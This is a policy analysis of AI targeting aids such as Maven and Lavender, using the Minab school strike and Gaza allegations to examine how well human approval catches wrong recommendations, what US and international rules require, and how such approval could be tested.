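The Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the US military, combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. It classifies targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike plans, according to Air Force Times. It can also suggest targets, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). In this report's terms, it is both an information aid and a recommendation aid.

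*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the military relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons in its war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. *What is Human in Judgment?* says that before the war, one army unit used Maven and 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

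Albergotti reports that the system reduces hours or days of work to minutes, while the head of Central Command said that AI could help planners do such work in seconds, according to Defense One (2026). Neither figure measures how long an officer spends deciding whether to attack. An officer could spend an hour reading a target file that a computer assembled in seconds, or approve it immediately.

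The number of targets doesn't show whether AI made targeting decisions worse either. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that AI suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Over a 12-hour shift, that would allow about 14 minutes per target if 20 officers shared them equally, or 43 seconds if one officer had to approve them all. Analysts may also have put many of the targets struck on lists years earlier.

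### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Iranian officials said that at least 175 people died, most of them children. The missile stayed on course and hit a building that was on a US target list, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026).

*US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, by Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues, described the preliminary findings of a US military inquiry in March. The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base but was fenced off from it between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled it a military target, and officers at Central Command used that data to set the coordinates. Investigators examined whether AI was to blame, but officials said that human error probably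 caused the mistake and that new technology was unlikely to have done so.

Albergotti's sources also blamed people. They said the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas the base at Minab was a fixed target that would have long been on a list. The Decoder, summarizing a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in an intelligence tool. The tool wasn't connected to the official target database, so the warning never reached commanders.

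On this evidence, the strike shows people relying on wrong information from a computer, and the target database arguably qualifies as an information aid. But the strike shouldn't be counted as a case of an officer accepting a wrong recommendation from AI. Several people reviewed the site without correcting its entry in the database, which suggests that adding reviewers does little good if they all work from the same outdated record.

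Similar mistakes are possible without modern AI. In 1999, the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The resulting airstrike killed three people. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

Maven could still have contributed to the Minab strike by speeding up the campaign. Defense One argues that the strike shows that Maven moves targeting faster than people can validate its steps. That is plausible, since Barnes and colleagues note that officers sometimes don't verify information in the opening days of a war. But the database error had gone uncorrected for years without that time pressure. According to Albergotti, reviewers would normally have checked the target again one or two days before the attack. The argument depends on whether they did this check and whether the campaign's pace made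 it less thorough. It is also unclear whether Central Command used an optional procedure for vetting the intelligence behind a target.

If speed did play a part, the harm would not show up in a comparison between right and wrong advice. An aid that doubles the number of decisions can leave less time for each one, including those on which it gives no advice. More attacks also mean more mistakes unless accuracy improves enough to offset the increase. In an invented example, 500 strikes with a 2 percent error rate hit 10 wrong targets, while 3,000 strikes with a 1 percent error rate hit 30.

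Albergotti argues, by contrast, that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school. The school had its own website. An automatic comparison with public maps seems well worth having, but one missed school doesn't show how many others such a check would find or how many false warnings it would produce.

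The official findings on the school strike may change this assessment. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had been used to identify the school. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that senators demanded the inquiry's findings in July. In mid-October the Pentagon was planning to withhold them until after the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

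### Lavender

Israel has used a system called Lavender in Gaza to help identify suspected members of armed groups. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported allegations from Israeli intelligence officers that they had often spent about 20 seconds on a person Lavender marked before authorising an attack. The officers said they mainly checked that the person was a man, and that they knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. The Israeli military denied that Lavender was a list of people approved for attack. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

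*What is Human in Judgment?* largely sides with critics of the original story. It calls the claim that operators had only seconds to decide "likely incorrect" and attributes the use of Lavender to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept under Israel's rules of engagement.

More than one of these explanations could be true. Review times could have differed between units and phases of the war, and a commander could have accepted weaker evidence while allowing very little time to check it. The second explanation isn't reassuring, because lowering the confidence required for an attack puts more wrongly identified people on the list, however long an officer spends on each name.

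If the allegations are accurate, the review barely tested human judgement. Of every 1,000 people the system marked, about 100 would be wrongly identified. Checking that each person was a man would remove only the women and perhaps some of the children. An officer could do that check perfectly and still approve an attack on every wrongly identified man. These errors would get through because of what the officers had been told to check, and this could happen even if none of them trusted the system.

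### How accurate are the aids themselves?

During the Iran war, the news site The Slop repeated a claim that Maven was about 60 percent accurate, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. The site credits the figures to Forbes, but they date from press coverage in 2024 and describe an older version of Maven, so they don't measure its accuracy in 2026.

Even in 2024, the figures didn't show that Maven made analysts less accurate, because they compared analysts working alone (84 percent accuracy) with the software working alone (60 percent). If analysts had accepted all of Maven's answers, their accuracy would have fallen to 60 percent. If they had used Maven only to find places worth examining and then identified the objects themselves, they could have searched far more ground without losing any accuracy.

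The 10 percent error rate alleged for Lavender seems to be the share of marked people who were wrongly identified. It doesn't measure how many members of armed groups the system missed or how often analysts would have been wrong without it. It also depends on who counts as a member of an armed group, which the Israeli military and its critics may disagree about.

The press accounts of Maven in Iran by Albergotti and The Decoder give speeds and numbers of targets, but not how often its recommendations were right or how often officers rejected them. An armed force could collect these figures by logging each recommendation and decision and later checking a random sample against better intelligence. To measure unaided accuracy (U), it could remove the recommendations from some of the same target files and give them to analysts after the attacks, so no one would have to fight without the aid.

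## How much protection does human approval of recommended attacks give?

A rule that a person must approve every recommended attack protects people only if approvers reject wrong recommendations. For an approver, wrong-advice accuracy (W) is roughly the share of the aid's errors that they correct. W can understate the protection when there are many possible answers, because someone who rejects a wrong pairing and then picks another wrong one still counts as wrong. An approver who could only say yes or no would stop that attack by rejecting the pairing.

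### One thousand recommendations

Suppose an aid is right about 800 of its 1,000 recommendations, and correct-advice accuracy (C) is 95 percent. Unaided accuracy (U) is 89 percent and W is 70 percent, as in the 2007 battlefield experiment. The table shows the number of errors if the aid acts alone, if people decide without it, and if people approve or change each of its recommendations.

| | Errors when the aid is right (800) | Errors when the aid is wrong (200) | All errors |
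|---|---|---|---|
| Aid alone | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| People alone | 88 | 22 | 110 |
| People with the aid | 40 | 60 | 100 |

In the 200 cases where the aid is wrong, people make 60 errors with it and 22 without it. They still correct 140 of the aid's errors, and requiring human approval halves the total number of errors the aid would make alone. Approval can therefore be well worth having, even though approvers do worse on wrong advice than they would unaided.

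The advantage over people working alone is much smaller, and it disappears if C is below about 94 percent.

### When approval makes the result less accurate

An approver also does some damage, by overruling correct recommendations. As a share of all recommendations, the approver corrects (1 − r)W and spoils r(1 − C), where r is the aid's reliability. Approval makes the result less accurate than the aid alone when the second quantity is larger, which happens when:

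r > W / (W + 1 − C)

With the values above, the threshold is 0.70/0.75, or about 93 percent. If the aid were right 99 percent of the time, it would make 10 errors in 1,000 recommendations. The approver would correct 7 of them and overturn about 50 recommendations that were right.

The same formula gives a threshold for each experiment with separate figures for C and W.

| Experiment | C | W | Reliability above which approval lowers accuracy |
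|---|---|---|---|
| Battlefield engagement, 2012, low enzyme activity | 90.8% | 86.5% | 90% |
| Battlefield engagement, 2012, high enzyme activity | 90.6% | 75.4% | 89% |
| Air traffic control, 2021 | 94% | 73% | 92% |
| Choosing uncrewed vehicles, aid with graphs | 91% | 73% | 89% |
| Simulated drone strikes, 2024, first experiment | 91% | 34% | 79% |

These thresholds weaken the case for human approval on grounds of accuracy alone, because a commander would presumably want a targeting aid whose accuracy exceeds them. Bartlett and McCarley's participants were less accurate than the aid they used, at 90 percent compared with 93 percent.

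The thresholds would probably be higher for people used to a very reliable aid, because they would overrule it less. If C rose to 99 percent and W stayed at 70 percent, approval would improve accuracy until the aid was right 98.6 percent of the time. If W also fell to 40 percent because they trusted the aid more, the threshold would drop only to 97.6 percent. For a reliable aid, how often approvers reject good advice affects overall accuracy more than how often they catch bad advice.

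### Why accuracy may not settle the matter

An approver who can only say yes or no can't cause a wrongful attack that the aid didn't recommend. Their mistaken rejections let targets escape, while their correct rejections prevent attacks on the wrong people. If one wrongful attack is as bad as k missed targets, approval reduces harm when:

k(1 − r)W > r(1 − C)

If people reject 70 percent of wrong recommendations (W) and approve 95 percent of correct ones (C), requiring human approval for an aid that is right 99 percent of the time reduces harm if a wrongful attack is worse than about 7 missed targets. If the aid is right 99.9 percent of the time, a wrongful attack has to be worse than about 71 missed targets. Many people would judge an attack that kills civilians to be worse than 7 missed targets, and some would judge it worse than 71. In air defence, a missed target can do more harm, because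 rejecting a correct recommendation can let a missile hit a crowded base.

An aid may also be much less reliable in combat than in tests. Suppose it is right 97 percent of the time in familiar conditions and 80 percent of the time when an enemy uses new decoys. Human approval would add about 28 errors per 1,000 recommendations in familiar conditions and prevent 100 per 1,000 against the decoys. It would improve average accuracy if more than about 22 percent of recommendations were made against the decoys.

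That calculation may overstate how much approval helps when the aid becomes less reliable. Approval protects against such a drop only if approvers can still recognise errors, and months of good advice could make them less likely to notice when the aid starts failing. If W fell to 40 percent against the decoys, approval would prevent only 40 errors there, and the unfamiliar conditions would have to account for about 41 percent of recommendations.

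People may also know things the aid doesn't. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* argues that people should always be able to override lethal systems. Its reasons include changes in the commander's goals, the risk of killing friendly troops, and events the automation can't handle. An officer who has just heard by radio that a friendly patrol has moved can stop an attack that looks correct based on all the aid's data. But approvers provide little protection if they see only the same outdated record as the software, as the reviewers of the Minab school site did.

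Legal responsibility is a separate reason for human approval. There is no answer key for judging whether the expected civilian deaths from an attack are excessive compared with the military advantage, so r and W can't fully describe how well anyone makes that judgement. An armed force may reasonably want an accountable person to make it even if software identifies vehicles more accurately. However, holding someone responsible afterwards doesn't protect anyone if that person had no realistic chance to judge the strike beforehand.

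### What US policy asks for

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. According to the U.S. Department of War, weapons must be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The people who authorise or operate them must use appropriate care and follow the law of war. The weapons must also have shown suitable performance and reliability under realistic conditions.

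The last requirement comes closest to testing human approval, because a realistic trial of a weapon could include its operators. But it applies to the system's performance, and a system could pass with a high average score even if its operators accepted most of its errors. The clause on human judgement sets no accuracy level. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises the Pentagon for keeping that wording from 2012 without clarifying it.

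The directive also doesn't require a person to approve each attack. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, argues that the phrase "human in the loop" misleads people because it suggests continuous oversight that even existing conventional weapons don't have. The article points out that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, and that people exercise their judgement when they authorise force, before a weapon is deployed. This may be the only workable arrangement when an enemy has cut communications. But someone who judges a mission only before launch can't correct a wrong identification made an hour later. The protection they provide comes from the limits they set on where, when and against what the weapon may act.

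It is also disputed whether the directive covers software that only selects targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that officials should treat software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, and update the definition to say so. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive contains no specific testing protocols for AI. An aid like Maven could therefore influence thousands of attacks without clearly falling under the rule about realistic testing.

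On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires AI systems to be reliable, robust and controllable. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including conditions a system was not intended for. This requirement would address part of the problem with decoys.

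The memorandum also calls for standard testing methods and for a curriculum on AI's capabilities and limitations, each within 120 days. But all the properties it defines are properties of the machine, and its public text doesn't call for measuring how people decide when the machine is wrong.

O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that the panel approved such rules in July. Humans can keep authority over lethal force without using it well, since an officer who approved every recommendation would still have it.

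Even good rules would help only if people carried them out. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six of the ten officials had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment.

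Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But without monitoring after deployment, the Pentagon couldn't find out whether approvers catch as many errors in the field as in tests. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026.

### What the international texts ask for

Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* by October 2024. *What is Human in Judgment?* quotes the declaration as saying that states should train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its capabilities and limitations. One stated aim is "to mitigate the risk of automation bias".

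This clause explicitly covers approvers and reflects the fact that having a person in the process isn't enough. But it calls for training without calling for evidence that the training worked, so a state could lecture every officer on automation bias and never check whether they rejected more wrong recommendations afterwards.

The UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons produced a slightly stronger draft in May 2025. It calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Detecting the bias presumably means comparing people's decisions with and without wrong advice, so on a strict reading states would have to estimate both W and U. On a looser reading, they could mitigate the bias without detecting it and would not need those estimates. The draft also sets no acceptable level of bias.

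The governments behind the talks had told their expert group to formulate elements of an international instrument "without prejudging its nature", and to report to a review conference in 2026. That mandate left open whether any rules would be legally binding, and it didn't call for human approval or for measuring how well approval works. Rules limited to autonomous weapons could also exclude decision aids that recommend a target and wait for an officer's approval.

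Some of the most practical work may happen below national policy, in procedures for individual units. A unit procedure can state what an approver must check and how long they should have, which phrases like "appropriate levels" leave open. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares allied policies on AI targeting and offers five draft unit procedures because formal doctrine hasn't yet supplied them.

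### Limit the aid, train the approver or distrust fast approval?

Parasuraman and his co-authors would automate the gathering and analysis of information to a high level, but keep the automation of decisions "at a moderate level" unless designers can assure perfect reliability. They argue that people with an information aid still work out the value of each option for themselves, whereas people with a recommendation may stop looking for alternatives. Cummings's finding of automation bias when software ranked the Tomahawk missiles supports the same caution.

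It is unclear what a moderate level of decision automation would be. In the battlefield experiment, wrong advice sharply reduced accuracy with all three recommendation aids, including the ranked list, which the same paper classes as a low level of decision automation. Replacing the single best pairing with the top three would therefore follow the design guidance but might not avoid the harm. The evidence better supports removing recommendations altogether, although that would also remove the gains from correct advice.

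The paper also proposes adaptive automation, in which the amount of help changes during a mission. For example, an aid might show only distances during a quiet period and start recommending pairings when several enemies appear at once. This would keep operators practised at making their own decisions. But the recommendations would arrive just when operators had the least time to check them. Critics had also already warned in the 1990s that such systems could be less predictable.

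Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin put more faith in training. *What is Human in Judgment?* attributes automation bias mainly to human factors and training, and presents the West Point cadets as evidence that officers can learn to trust AI about as much as it deserves. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, by 6.9 percentage points, while more of the public agreed than disagreed, by 26.6 points. The cadets' skepticism is healthy in an approver, but attitudes to AI had no significant link to following wrong advice.

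The survey also suggests that training could prevent only some of the errors that wrong recommendations cause. Given 200 wrong recommendations, cadets who switched to wrong answers at the rate seen in the survey would make about 17 additional errors, and members of the public would make about 36. Training would prevent about 19 errors and leave 17 even if it explained the whole difference, which is doubtful because the cadets were much better at identifying aircraft. The three researchers add that sergeants and more senior officers might respond differently.

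Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo are more sceptical of approval. The same paper lists them among scholars who warn that badly introduced aids could turn officers from active decision-makers into passive recipients of an algorithm's output. On this view, an officer who quickly clicks "approve" may satisfy a rule about human control without exercising any real judgement.

Human review can be quick and still catch bad advice. People in the 2012 battlefield experiment had ten seconds per map, yet they decided correctly in 75 to 87 percent of the cases where the advice was wrong, because the evidence was in front of them and the rules were simple. Approving a strike on a building can require reading several intelligence reports and estimating who is inside, which nobody can do in ten seconds. The worry about quick approval is therefore strongest when checking takes much longer than the time allowed,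 as it would have in Gaza if the allegations of 20-second reviews are accurate.

An armed force can't show that its officers exercise judgement by reporting how often they reject recommendations. In the example of 1,000 recommendations, treated as yes-or-no decisions, the approver rejects 180, of which 140 are wrong and 40 are right. Someone who rejected 180 at random would reject about 36 wrong ones and 144 right ones. Both reject 18 percent, so the measure that matters is how much more often officers reject wrong recommendations than right ones.

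Commanders can also cause the problem through their orders. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin point out that if standing procedures require personnel to trust an aid more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation causes the resulting errors, not individual bias. Training the approver wouldn't help then, because the approver would be following the procedure.

An experiment could compare the three positions' predictions. If the case for limiting aids is right, people given only information should have a higher W than people given a recommendation. If training works, it should raise officers' W without lowering their C. If fast approval isn't real judgement, W should fall steeply as the time limit shortens.

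### An acceptance test for approval

Before using a targeting aid, an armed force could test it with the officers who would approve its recommendations. It would randomly assign them to work with or without the aid, and give both groups the same target files, time limits and other duties. Experts would establish the right answer to each file beforehand, using evidence the officers don't see. A third group could use a version of the aid that gives the same information but no recommendations.

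The testers would deliberately make some of the recommendations wrong. Random errors simplify the statistics but don't resemble real failures, so the testers should also include errors caused by decoys, outdated records and civilian buildings that look like military ones.

The number of wrong recommendations needed depends on how large a loss the testers want to detect. The estimates below assume that U is 89 percent and that the test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real loss at the usual 5 percent significance level.

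| Loss on wrong advice | Decisions needed per group, if independent | Officers needed per group, at ten decisions each |
|---|---|---|
| 19 points | 70 | 14 |
| 10 points | 210 | 40 |
| 5 points | 730 | 140 |

The last column uses an assumed correlation of 0.1 between one officer's decisions, which nearly doubles the number required because ten decisions by one officer provide less information than ten by different officers. The true correlation could be higher, so a small pilot study should come first.

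A fairly small study could therefore detect a loss as large as the one in the battlefield experiment. Detecting a loss of 5 percentage points would take a large study, though a loss of that size would still mean 10 more bad decisions over 200 wrong recommendations. The West Point comparison gives an idea of the precision to expect. Even with 870 rounds of wrong advice across both groups, the 95 percent confidence interval for the cadets' rate of following it ran from 4.4 to 12.1 percent.

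A small test will often miss a real loss, so finding no significant loss doesn't show that approval is safe. The armed force should have to show that any loss is smaller than a limit it set in advance. If there were no loss, a test would need about 480 independent decisions per group to have an 80 percent chance of ruling out a loss of more than 5 points, with a 5 percent risk of passing an aid whose loss was at the limit. Showing that approvers miss fewer than 1 percent of wrong recommendations would require them to catch about 300 in a row.

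More reliable aids take much longer to test. An officer would see ten wrong recommendations in 50 decisions if the aid were right 80 percent of the time, but in 1,000 decisions if it were right 99 percent of the time. At a minute per decision, the first test would take 50 minutes and the second nearly 17 hours. Testers could save time by planting errors more often, but W would then probably look better than it would be in the field.

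One solution is to give each officer a long run of correct recommendations followed by a single wrong one, as Manzey and colleagues did with their life-support system. This measures approval when trust is highest, but it needs far more people, because detecting a 10-point loss would take about 210 officers in each group. A mixed design seems more practical, in which most officers get several wrong recommendations and a smaller number get only one, late in a long session.

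The testers should report C, W and U separately and count wrongful attacks apart from missed targets. They should also report how accurate the aid would have been alone, so that commanders can see both the errors that human approval introduces and those it prevents. The standard testing methods that the White House ordered in June 2026 would be an obvious place for this requirement. An armed force would have to repeat at least part of the test after any major software change, because an update that makes the aid more reliable could also make its users less likely to catch the remaining errors.
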